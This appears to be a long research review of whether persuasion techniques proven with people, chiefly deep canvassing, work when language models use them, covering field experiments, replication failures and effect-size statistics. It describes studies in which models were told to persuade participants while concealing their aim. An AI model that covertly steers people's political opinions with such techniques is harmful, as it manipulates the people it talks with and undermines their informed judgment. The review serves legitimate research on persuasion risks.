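# Why influence techniques proven with people transfer poorly or well to language models

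## What it means for a technique to be proven and to transfer

An influence technique is a describable way of changing what people think or do, such as asking for a small commitment before a large one, or moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. Psychologists and political scientists have long tested such techniques with human persuaders, mostly in laboratories and surveys, and occasionally in the field with people who had not volunteered for an experiment. More recently, researchers have given language models the same techniques as written instructions, and found that some techniques keep their advantage while others lose it.

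Deep canvassing is the clearest example of how a technique proven with people can transfer poorly to language models. It is a conversation of about ten minutes or more in which a canvasser (someone who knocks on doors or telephones strangers for a campaign or community group) listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with a voter. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, found that such conversations made attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people slightly more favourable. The change in attitudes to immigrants lasted at least four months. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, call the in-person version the "gold standard" for durable change on polarising topics. Yet when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political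 Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave models one of eight instructions at random, models told to use deep canvassing moved opinions less than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. In these experiments, participants exchange typed messages with the model. Beforehand, the researchers write a prompt, an instruction that the participants do not see. Hackenburg and colleagues named the position to argue for, asked the model to say hello and start persuading, and told it not to reveal its aim. They then added a passage on method. In a strategy prompt, researchers tell the model which influence technique to use. An information prompt is a strategy prompt in which the technique is to rely on facts and evidence. In a basic prompt, they tell the model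 only to be as persuasive as it can.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Proving that a technique works depends on random assignment. Researchers randomly assign some people to have a persuasive conversation and others not to. In a large sample, the two groups then have roughly the same mix of ages, party loyalties and stubbornness, so any later difference between their average opinions is the effect of the conversation, give or take sampling error. Most studies also ask for opinions beforehand. People differ from one another far more than any conversation changes them, and adjusting for these differences makes a small effect easier to detect. Other background data can help very little. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) reports that commercial and administrative records predicted half a per cent of the variation in voters' answers,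 and so cut the necessary sample by half a per cent. Earlier answers to the same questions can predict much more.

The control group, the people who do not get the conversation under test, can have one of three experiences.

A no-contact control group only answers the surveys. This design needs a large sample in door-to-door canvassing, because canvassers reach only some of the people on their list. Broockman and colleagues give an example in which canvassers reach 20 per cent of the people they try and shift those people by 5 percentage points. Nobody knows which members of the control group would have opened the door, so the researchers have to compare whole groups, and the measured effect shrinks to 5 × 0.20 = 1 percentage point. The necessary sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes twenty-five times the sample, about 80,000 survey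 responses instead of 3,200.

A placebo control group gets contact without persuasion. In Kalla and Broockman's immigration experiment, a canvasser knocked, confirmed who was there and chatted about an unrelated topic for about a minute. The researchers could then compare people who answered the door in each group. In online studies, the placebo can be a video or a conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed most of their control group a video unrelated to politics. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *AI and Persuasion*, had their control group talk with a model about smartphones, in a conversation with the same structure as the persuasive one. The smartphone chat is the stricter placebo because it also controls for any effect of talking with a model.

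An active control group gets a different attempt at persuasion. Kalla and Broockman included one too, in which canvassers gave voters the supportive arguments and corrected common misconceptions but did not exchange stories with them. Without such a group, researchers cannot tell whether a technique adds anything to ordinary arguing.

Effects fade, so good studies include a follow-up. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Every follow-up also loses people, and this attrition is most damaging when the treatment causes it. Suppose phone calls for one candidate annoy the rival's supporters so much that they ignore the later survey. The group that got the calls will look friendlier to the candidate although nobody has changed their mind. Few people leave during a short online session. In the study by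 Hackenburg and colleagues, 1.7 to 3.5 per cent did. There were some signs that the losses differed between groups, but the main results held when the researchers filled the gaps with people's earlier answers. Field studies lose many more. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers reached 2,374 people in the immigration experiment, and 1,384 answered the last survey, three to six months later. The researchers found no evidence that the losses differed between groups.

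### Percentage points, d, and why equal numbers can mislead

Researchers state effects in two units, one of which is the percentage point (pp). It can measure two kinds of difference. Hackenburg and colleagues use it for the gap between two group averages on a 0–100 scale of agreement. Chen, Kalla and Le's study mainly uses it for the gap between two percentages, such as the share of each group that supports a policy. The two measures are not interchangeable. If a tenth of the participants move from just below the middle of the scale to just above it, support rises by ten points but the average hardly changes.

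The standardised effect, d, divides the difference between group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

If a conversation moves the average by 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale, and answers have a standard deviation of 25, then the effect size is d = 2.5 ÷ 25 = 0.10. On the same scale, d = 0.08 is a shift of 2 points. Both shifts are small. If opinions follow a bell curve and d = 0.10, the typical treated person would score higher than about 54 of every 100 people in the control group.

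Using d puts studies with different questionnaires on one scale, but d also depends on how spread out the scores are. The same 2.5 points give d = 0.125 if the standard deviation is 20. A more uniform sample or a less noisy questionnaire therefore raises d even if no one is more persuaded.

There are larger reasons not to equate a doorstep d of 0.10 with an online one. Kalla and Broockman's main estimates average over everyone who came to the door and gave their name, including those who then declined to talk; about 70 per cent of the people reached for the full conversation finished it. Online participants have agreed to take part and expect payment. The doorstep outcomes are measured days or months later, in a survey that looks unconnected with the visit, whereas online outcomes are usually measured moments after the conversation, on the same screen. The topics also differ, since attitudes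 to unauthorised immigrants are among the harder ones to shift, while the British policy questions in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues included whether to favour high-speed rail over local transport. Nearly all of these differences inflate the online figure relative to the doorstep one. Broockman and colleagues write that an experiment able to detect d = 0.10 could cost under $500 as an online survey and over $1,000,000 in the field with the designs then common, though their own improved design lowers the field cost to around $20,000 in a typical case.

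Even two online samples can give different estimates of the same effect. Chen and colleagues took the human benchmark for their models on the minimum wage from an earlier experiment, in which a campaign advertisement had moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points. The setting was nearly identical, and the two samples differed only slightly on ten background characteristics, but the effect fell to 5.9 points when the researchers reweighted the old result to match the new sample. The difference is 3.8 points, and a comparison between a model in one study and people in another can easily be off by that much.

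### Three senses of transfer

When people say that a technique transfers to language models, they may mean any of three things.

People who say a technique transfers may mean that its *effect* does, so that a model using the technique changes minds more than no persuasion does. A placebo control is enough to test this. Costello and colleagues' model-led deep canvassing on immigration passes this test. It led to less prejudice (d = −0.12) and more support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14) than a placebo chat about smartphones.

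People who say a technique transfers may mean *parity*, that the model achieves with the technique what people achieve with it. An effect size (Cohen's d) from a different study is weak evidence of this, so testing parity requires human persuaders and models in the same experiment, on the same topic and with participants from the same pool. Head-to-head contests such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) are relevant, but when each side can argue however it likes, the result compares the persuaders and doesn't isolate the effect of the technique.

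Transfer can also mean that a technique keeps its lead over the other available strategies. Testing this requires an active control, and deep canvassing failed such a test in the 2025 comparison. The lead can also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues found that, compared with a plain instruction to persuade, an information prompt made Claude and Grok models more persuasive and GPT models less persuasive.

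The following figures are invented. They show average support for some policy, on a 0–100 scale, after each kind of conversation.

| Invented averages | Human persuader | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary arguing | 51 | 56 |
| Deep canvassing | 54 | 54 |

Deep canvassing is worth 4 points in both columns, so the effect and parity have transferred. Its lead over ordinary arguing has not transferred, because deep canvassing is ahead by 3 points when people do it and behind by 2 when the model does. The difference comes from ordinary arguing, which is worth 1 point for the invented canvasser and 6 for the model.

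So a lead always depends on what the technique is compared with. Kalla and Broockman's comparison was with canvassers making a fixed set of arguments, whereas a model given a basic prompt is free to do whatever works, which may include a good deal of listening. Leads are also harder to measure than effects. Detecting the 2-point deficit in the table takes about four times the sample needed to detect the 4-point effect, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference. A small study can therefore easily confirm that a technique works without being able to show whether it is the best choice.

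### Why a technique might lose its lead

Hackenburg and colleagues word their result carefully, writing that the psychological strategies were "just less effective as implemented by the LLMs in our context". That wording leaves at least four explanations open, and several could be true at once.

The model may not carry out the technique as designed. How closely a conversation follows the design is called implementation fidelity, and there is reason to question it here. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers had training and a script built around exchanging personal stories. The models had a one-paragraph prompt to ask open questions and listen reflectively, then offer evidence or anecdotes once the user's view was clear. Storytelling was a separate prompt. If low fidelity is the problem, parts of the technique should be missing from the transcripts, and conversations closer to the design should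 persuade more.

A technique may also transfer poorly because the speaker is a model, even if the words are right. It may depend on a relational precondition, a feature of the tie between speaker and listener such as lived experience or mutual disclosure. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers asked voters about a time when someone showed them compassion, a question the canvassers could also answer from their own lives. A model has no such memory, so it can only borrow a story or make one up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as less empathic. If this explanation is right, the same text should be less persuasive when readers believe a machine wrote it.

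Another possibility is that the technique's effect was never as steady as "proven" suggests. Heterogeneity is real variation in a technique's effect between settings, beyond sampling error. Kalla and Broockman's three deep canvassing experiments gave effects of d = 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, and chance may or may not explain the difference. If deep canvassing works well in some settings and badly in others, a disappointing result with a model may come from one more setting where it works badly. In that case, the results of other human canvassers should vary just as widely.

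Finally, the model may be able to persuade people more by spending the same time on facts. At the doorstep, canvassers added stories to their arguments, and conversations averaged 11 minutes with stories and 5 without. The models had at most ten turns under every prompt, so any turn spent drawing the participant out was not spent on facts. That matters little for a canvasser who has only a handful of facts to offer, but it could matter a great deal for a model that can produce relevant claims, true or false, for as long as anyone will read them. If this explanation is right, deep canvassing should beat no persuasion but lose to the information prompt, and lose by most where that prompt most increases claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation). Unlike the other three explanations, this one doesn't require the technique to be weaker when a model uses it. It is the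 case shown in the invented table.

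## Field experiments on canvassing by people

Leaving out part of deep canvassing can explain a language model's poor result only if that part matters when people canvass. Campaigners developed the technique as a combination of listening, stories and arguments. Researchers have since tested these parts separately in a series of field experiments, and some had less effect than the theory behind them predicted.

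### Origins and a retracted study

The Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after losing the campaign against Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. According to Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes*, traditional canvassers ask a few questions to find out who supports a cause, then move on to the next door. Canvassers from the Center's Leadership LAB, which Dave Fleischer headed, stayed for ten minutes or more and got voters to talk about their own lives.

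In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study that appeared to prove that this worked. Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, reported that a single conversation could change minds about same-sex marriage, but that the change lasted only if the canvasser was gay. Broockman and Kalla admired the study and wanted to follow LaCour's procedures in their own planned experiment in Miami, where Fleischer had asked Broockman to evaluate a new campaign. Broockman told Chipman (2016), in *Fighting Transphobia in 10 Minutes*, that trying to follow those procedures step by step exposed the study's problems. With Peter Aronow, they showed that the voters' supposed starting opinions were statistically indistinguishable from answers to an existing national survey, and that the later changes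 in opinion followed a bell curve more perfectly than real answers do.

*Science* retracted the paper on 28 May 2015. PBS reported that LaCour denied the accusations but had no proof, saying the original data no longer existed. According to Scientific American, he fabricated much of the data. The retraction removed the best evidence for deep canvassing but provided none against it, and Broockman told Chipman the hypothesis was "just unproven".

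### The South Florida experiment

Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their experiment in Miami. The county had outlawed discrimination against transgender people in December 2014, and SAVE, a South Florida LGBT organisation, feared a backlash. In June 2015, 56 canvassers set out to visit 1,825 voters who had already answered what looked like an unrelated university survey. Half were assigned a conversation about transgender people and half a placebo conversation about recycling. In total, 501 came to the door.

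The persuasive conversation lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, then encouraged them to relate that experience to what transgender people go through. Psychologists call this analogic perspective-taking, which means understanding another person's situation by recalling a similar one of your own.

The conversations raised voters' warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from 0 to 100. This was larger than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The treated voters were still more accepting in the last survey, three months later.

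The results on the anti-discrimination law were less consistent. Canvassing had no detectable effect on support for the law in the surveys at three days and three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it in the question from the six-week survey onwards. Treated voters were then 0.36 points more supportive than the placebo group on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.40 points immediately after voters watched an attack advertisement, and 0.30 points at three months. The researchers registered their reasons for the change before running the six-week survey, which is a good safeguard, but the 0.40 and 0.30 differences are statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

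Transgender and non-transgender canvassers were both effective, which contradicts the retracted paper's claim about identity. Broockman guessed that experience mattered more. When the results came out, the two researchers told Retraction Watch, in *Science advances incrementally* (2016), that they had "an experimentally proven method", and pointed campaigners to a guide by the Leadership LAB. Broockman was more guarded with Chipman, stressing that this was one study and that a similar canvass on abortion had found no effect. No one could tell which part of the conversation produced the effect, because every treated voter was meant to get all of it.

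### One conversation at the door

The fullest public account of a deep canvassing conversation is in People's Action Institute's *Building a Bigger We* (2020). In 2019, members of People's Action, a network of community organisations, canvassed rural and small-town voters in Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. They used an eight-step conversation to try to win support for a universal healthcare system that would include unauthorised immigrants.

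1. The canvasser knocks, confirms the voter's name and notes on a list that the voter came to the door.
2. The canvasser asks what the voter thinks of universal healthcare, and why, and then asks the same about including unauthorised immigrants. Whatever the answer, the canvasser shows interest and neither pleasure nor displeasure.
3. They exchange stories about immigrants. If the voter knows an immigrant, the canvasser asks how they met and how that person's life must feel. The canvasser tells a story in any case, and asks whether the voter can relate to any of it.
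4. They exchange stories about needing help. The canvasser asks about a time when the voter or a loved one had to pay for or get healthcare, and describes a struggle of their own to make it easier to answer.
5. Only now does the canvasser make the case for including immigrants, linking hostility to immigrants with the economic interests of the rich.
6. The canvasser brings up contradictions in what the voter has said, for example that immigrants do a lot for the country but that citizens should come first, and they talk them through.
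7. The canvasser returns to the voter's objections and answers them, with facts where there are some. The protocol holds this back until the two have built some rapport, so that the voter does not feel threatened.
8. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion again, and whether and why it has changed. Saying so aloud is supposed to make the change last.

This order follows from a theory of why people resist persuasion, set out in Kalla and Broockman's 2020 study. Giving way in an argument means admitting an error, and it can leave people feeling manipulated. Explicit arguments also invite counterarguments. For example, a voter who is told that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they still compete for jobs. A story is harder to rebut. Conceding a point should also feel less threatening when the listener doesn't judge, and ideally voters draw the conclusion themselves.

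This kind of canvassing takes preparation. The People's Action canvassers practised through role play, watched videos of earlier conversations and shadowed experienced colleagues, and the team revised its script for ten weeks. Kalla and Broockman's partner organisations spent about two months preparing for the 2018 immigration canvass. The organisations tried asking voters about a time they had shown compassion to someone else, but dropped the question because it produced less understanding of immigrants' situation than asking about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion.

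### Three experiments on stories

Kalla and Broockman's 2020 study is the main evidence that exchanging stories matters. It involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, including those who got a placebo conversation, in seven places across the United States. None of the seven partner organisations had run such a canvass before.

In the first experiment, canvassers in central Tennessee, Fresno and Orange County talked with voters about unauthorised immigrants in the months before the 2018 midterm elections. Half of the treated voters were assigned to hear only arguments, and the other half were assigned the same conversation plus an exchange of stories. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. With the stories, voters on average strongly supported 33 per cent of the inclusive policies in the survey, against 29 per cent in the placebo group. Support of any strength rose by only 2.2 percentage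 points, just short of statistical significance, so part of the change probably came from existing supporters becoming firmer.

The effect outlasted an election campaign in which President Trump warned voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. It also held among Republicans.

It is less certain that stories work better than arguments than that they work better than a placebo. Averaged over all the surveys, stories outperformed arguments by d = 0.06 on policy views and 0.05 on prejudice. The difference was clear after one week, not statistically significant on either measure after one month, and significant only for policy views in the final survey. The conversations with stories were also more than twice as long, so the extra time might have contributed. Kalla and Broockman reply that lengthening the shorter conversation with more arguments would only have replaced one confound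 with another, and that a longer conversation did no better in their second experiment.

That second experiment, held in 2016 in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale, dealt with attitudes to transgender people. Some canvassers showed voters a smartphone video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet, until other customers intervened. They then discussed it without judging, but were not supposed to tell their own stories or ask for the voter's. Other canvassers showed the same video and also exchanged personal stories with voters. The canvassers largely followed these instructions. Voters told a story of their own in 69 per cent of the conversations meant to include one, and in 12 per cent of the rest.

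The video was about as effective without the exchange as with it, though the study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. The study does show that a story about someone neither the canvasser nor the voter has met can change attitudes. Showing an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys left the effects essentially unchanged.

In the third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories with people by telephone, and the conversations were shorter and the effects smaller than in person. They called people in the same four areas who lived outside the canvassed neighbourhoods or whose households had never answered the door. People were not randomly assigned to a call or a visit, so the smaller effects may be due to differences between the two groups as much as to the use of the telephone.

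The following effects are values of d, averaged over the follow-up surveys, and compare each kind of conversation with a placebo.

| Topic | Conversation | Average length | Reduction in prejudice | Gain in policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised immigrants | Arguments only | 5 minutes | None detectable | None detectable |
| Unauthorised immigrants | Arguments and exchanged stories | 11 minutes | 0.07 | 0.09 |
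| Transgender people | Story on video | 7.7 minutes | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Transgender people | Story on video and exchanged stories | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Transgender people | Exchanged stories by telephone | 6.6 minutes | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The two doorstep conversations about transgender people were about half as effective as the one in South Florida. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a smaller effect before seeing the data, because the Los Angeles canvassers had years of practice and the new groups had none. That explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it by randomly assigning voters to experienced or inexperienced canvassers.

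Whether the canvasser belonged to the group made no significant difference in any of the three experiments. On immigration, the effect was d = 0.12 when the canvasser was an immigrant and 0.08 when not. The second figure is clearly above zero, so a canvasser doesn't need to be an immigrant to change minds. It is less clear whether being an immigrant helps, because the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.12 around the 0.04 difference. Immigrants could be twice as persuasive, and the experiment might not have detected it.

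### Hearing a story, telling one, and listening

Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separate three strategies that an exchange of stories can combine. Voters can recall a parallel experience of their own (analogic perspective-taking), describe what happened to a member of the group whom they know (vicarious perspective-giving), or hear about a group member's experience from the canvasser (perspective-getting). Across three field studies, leaving out the prompts for the first two did not weaken the effect. Conversations in which voters only heard a group member's story durably reduced prejudice.

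This result is surprising because the South Florida conversation centered on the question about the voter's own life. Broockman had told Chipman that what mattered was "the work they get the voter to do".

The 2019 People's Action canvass was also an experiment, run by Kalla and Broockman. Half of its persuasive conversations skipped the fourth step, the stories about needing help. People's Action Institute, whose canvass it was, reports that both versions had large and lasting effects. By its count, every 100 conversations produced about 8 new supporters of including unauthorised immigrants in public healthcare, a policy the canvassers had argued for at the door, and the change lasted at least five months. The gain was 5 per 100 for food stamps, which the canvassers had not mentioned.

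An online experiment in *Analogic Perspective-Taking and Attitudes Toward Political Organizations* (Hertel-Fernandez and Porter, 2021) supports the same conclusion without using canvassers. Participants watched a video of a union member describing what an Iowa teachers' union had done for teachers or the local community. Some then wrote about a similar experience of their own. The video alone improved attitudes toward the union about as much as the video and writing together, and slightly more in one analysis. Both versions also raised support for some policies that unions oppose, such as requiring regular votes on whether a union may keep representing its members. A follow-up survey suggested that people could not tell which policies would hurt a union. A story can therefore make people like a group more without moving their policy views in the intended direction.

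Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested listening, the part of deep canvassing that gives the technique its reputation for gentleness, separately from storytelling. Professional canvassers, posing as ordinary conversation partners, discussed unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the United States in video calls of about ten minutes. The researchers independently randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening, so they could measure the effect of each with and without the other.

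The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the change was still present five weeks later. As the theory predicts, good listening led participants to think better of the persuader and process the conversation more. But they were no more persuaded, and the story worked just as well without good listening.

*Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's announcement of the study, concludes that what persuaders say may matter more than how empathetically they say it. That seems right for people who are already in the conversation. But these participants had joined a video call, while a voter on a doorstep can shut the door at any moment. Listening could still matter a good deal to a canvass if it keeps voters talking long enough to hear the story, and this experiment would miss that effect. The study also covers only one topic.

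### Moral reframing at the door

Canvassers can also listen to find out what to say. Moral reframing requires knowing which values a voter holds, and a campaign can rarely predict that from its records. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* describes Kalla, Levine and Broockman's field experiment with Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which campaigns for abortion rights. The 52 canvassers listened for the moral values each voter expressed and then fitted their appeal to those values. KFF Health News reports that canvassers in Maine worked the voter's values into the personal story they told.

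Among 1,034 voters, the conversations greatly increased interest in taking action, though that interest may not lead to action. There was also some, weaker evidence that they changed policy views. Because the conversations combined stories, listening and moral reframing, the effects do not show how much the reframing added. But the study does show that canvassers can use moral reframing in a live conversation, adjusting to a stranger's values within minutes. This is consistent with the finding that good listening adds no persuasion, because canvassers here need to listen to the voter in order to choose the appeal.

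### Where canvassing failed or faded

The clearest failure is the earlier canvass on abortion, which Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon reported in their paper on the design of field experiments. Long conversations of the same general kind had no effect on abortion attitudes. The later study with Planned Parenthood used moral reframing and did better on the same topic, but nobody randomised voters between the two approaches, so the reframing may not be the reason.

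It is unclear why abortion should be different. Kalla and Broockman suggest that some stories fail to persuade on some topics. In the interview with Chipman, Broockman hypothesized that many people hold a political position because they know what they are supposed to think, and that a friendly conversation may be the first time they really make a decision about it. If so, deep canvassing should work least well on issues that people decided long ago. That would fit abortion in the United States, but the explanation is a guess made after the result was known.

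Null results are normal for doorstep persuasion. An earlier review by Kalla and Broockman of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact in general elections had minimal persuasive effects. Deep canvassing stands out even though its effects are small. The two researchers warn that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to detectably shift public opinion.

In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), Brock-Petroshius and Gilens tested two versions of a deep canvassing conversation about reducing the number of people in jail. One explicitly discussed racism against Black people in the criminal justice system, and the other left race out. Both increased support for the policy after one week, even though earlier attempts to discuss racism had often had no effect or backfired. The effects held up poorly after a message from the other side, and again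 at six months.

The effect weakened when people heard a counter-message, unlike in the transgender experiments, where opposing advertisements barely mattered. Its fading by six months conflicts less with earlier work, because most of the evidence for lasting effects stops at three to five months.

Nearly all of these studies are also limited by who takes part. For the 2018 immigration experiment, Kalla and Broockman invited 217,600 registered voters by post, and 7,870 of them, fewer than 4 per cent, completed the first survey. The people still answering at the end were slightly older, whiter and more politically active than those invited. Weighting the sample to correct for this usually made the effects larger, but weights can correct only for characteristics in the voter records.

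The other limit is that most of the evidence comes from Broockman and Kalla. They have published results against their own earlier theories, including the findings on listening and on the voter's own story, which is somewhat reassuring. The incarceration study is the only canvassing experiment here that neither of them worked on, and it found the least durable effect.

### The ingredients with support, and the untested ones

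Hearing a story about a member of the group is the part of canvassing with the best support. It worked at the door, on the telephone and in video calls, and also when the story came from a stranger on a screen. Voters do not seem to need to tell a story of their own, and canvassers do not need to belong to the group. The evidence against listening comes from a single experiment, though it was large and well designed.

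Kalla and Broockman never varied the last step of the protocol, in which voters say aloud whether they have changed their minds, so nobody knows whether it makes the effect larger or longer-lasting. Their first experiment added stories to arguments, so it cannot show what stories would do at a doorstep without arguments. They also leave open whether the technique works on subjects such as climate change, where fewer people have a personal story to tell, whether it changes how people vote, and what happens when both sides use it.

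These experiments also did not vary whether the persuader was human. When canvassers told a story, it was about themselves or someone they knew. When they played a video instead, they still discussed it with the voter in person. Even the online study of teachers' unions used a real union member describing real events. The evidence from human persuaders therefore supports telling true stories, but these experiments did not test invented ones.

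## How much proven techniques vary when people repeat them

When people repeat a proven technique on other people in a new place, the effect usually shrinks and sometimes disappears. Deep canvassing on transgender rights, for example, had about half the effect in four new cities that it had in South Florida. So a smaller effect with a language model means little until one knows how much the effect usually shrinks from one group of people to another. Part of the drop occurs because the first result overstated the effect, and the rest because techniques work better in some settings than in others.

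### Telling people to "be a voter"

Identity labelling means describing an action as a kind of person. In 2011 Bryan and colleagues reported that people who answered ten questions about being "a voter" were more likely to vote than people who answered the same questions about "voting". Their theory was that the noun makes voting part of who someone is, and that people vote to claim the label. In a California experiment with 88 people, 95.5 per cent of the noun group voted, against 81.8 per cent of the verb group. In New Jersey, with 214 people, the figures were 89.9 and 79.0 per cent. These gaps of 13.7 and 10.9 points are much larger than the effect of phone calls from volunteers, which are among the better ways to get people to vote and raise turnout by about 3 points.

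Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, asked 4,468 voters the same questions by telephone before the 2014 primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Turnout was 30.1 per cent with the noun and 31.1 per cent with the verb. A much shorter, ordinary reminder to vote worked better than either. Poor delivery by the callers is unlikely to explain why the noun did no better than the verb. The researchers listened to some calls to check that callers kept to the script, and people who heard the noun version gave more favourable answers about voting.

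Three of the four original authors objected that these primaries were too dull for anyone to care about being a voter. Gerber, Huber and Fang therefore repeated the experiment online the day before the 2016 presidential election (*Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, 2020). Turnout was 75.9 per cent with the noun, 78.5 per cent with the verb and 77.8 per cent after a placebo survey about shopping. The margin of error on the noun-verb difference was about 4 points either way, which rules out an 11-point gain.

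The state results show how the first finding could have come about by chance. In Ohio, where 223 people got one of the two versions, the noun version did better by 10.7 points, a statistically significant difference. That nearly matches the New Jersey result, which came from a sample of almost the same size, so a team that had worked only in Ohio could have published a success. In California, the noun version did worse by 9.8 points. None of the state differences was significant once the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and past voting.

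### Why first results run high

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. With 44 people in each group, as in the California experiment, a difference has to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 2 points, most studies of that size will find no significant difference, and any that finds a significant gain will overstate the effect more than sixfold.

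Researchers and journals favour significant results, which is called publication bias. Studies that overstate an effect by chance are therefore more likely to be published than those that fail to find one, so the average published effect is too high. If all the results were published, the overstatements and the failures would average out.

Research on nudges gives the best measure of how much published results overstate a technique's effect. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by rewording a letter, without changing the options or their prices. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The 126 included every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which are teams that test nudges for government. The academic nudges raised take-up, the share of people who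 did what the nudge encouraged, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to publication bias made worse by low statistical power. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, such as their topics, so very little comes from government staff carrying out good techniques badly. When they asked people to predict the nudge units' results, most guessed too high, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right.

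Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 nudge studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and concluded that no evidence of an effect remained after that adjustment. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) argued in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* that nudges can't be counted on to work well everywhere.

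Statistical corrections for publication bias rely on a pattern in which small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones. A 2025 review of health messages about what other people do, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, found this pattern too. But the corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing, and *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that the estimates will be wrong if those assumptions are wrong. The nudge units' record requires no such assumptions because DellaVigna and Linos had access to all the trials, as *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* explains. The 1.4-point effect they found is small but clearly above zero. Nudges are therefore more likely to have a small effect than none, and d = 0.43 is a poor guide to how well the next one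 will work.

### Real variation and the prediction interval

Publication bias cannot explain every failed replication. Two precise experiments had shown that letters assuring people their ballot was secret raised turnout among recently registered people who had not voted. *The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) found no effect from similar letters sent in Mississippi in 2014. Because the two earlier experiments agreed, it is plausible that the letters worked there but not in Mississippi, where turnout was already unusually low.

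Researchers measure this heterogeneity with a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats each setting as having its own true effect. The analysis estimates the mean of those true effects (μ) and their standard deviation (τ), which excludes sampling error.

These two numbers give a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting will probably lie. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

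μ ± 1.96 × τ

A hypothetical technique might have a mean effect of d = 0.08, similar to deep canvassing's, and a standard deviation of 0.06 between settings. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is 0.08 ± 0.12, or −0.04 to 0.20. Even if competent people repeated the technique in the same way, its effect would be less than half the average in about one new setting out of four, and it would backfire in about one out of eleven.

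A confidence interval describes only how precisely researchers know the mean effect, and it narrows as studies accumulate. With enough studies, they could be certain that the mean is 0.08 and still not know whether the next campaign's true effect will be 0.01 or 0.15. The campaign's measured result will vary even more because it also includes sampling error. If the campaign's sample is large enough to estimate its effect to within ±0.10, the measured result could easily fall anywhere from −0.07 to 0.23.

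Estimating τ takes many studies, and political advertising has enough of them, while deep canvassing does not. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every experiment that American campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. Nearly all of the campaigns were on the Democratic side or the left. The 146 experiments tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 respondents, who watched an advertisement or a placebo and then said how they would vote. Because the archive is complete, publication bias cannot distort it. The table gives the effects on vote choice in percentage points, and its last column applies the formula above.

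| Election | Mean effect (μ) | Standard deviation (τ) | Range for 95% of ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and state races | 2.27 | 1.42 | −0.5 to 5.1 |
| 2020, Congress and state races | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

Within a single election, it was common for an advertisement to be 50 per cent better or worse than average. The average also fell by about half between 2018 and 2020 in the races below the presidency, though the company and the general method were the same. So the spread in the invented example (τ is three-quarters of the mean) is plausible for a technique used across different cities, topics and canvassers.

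### Proof from the field, from surveys and from experts

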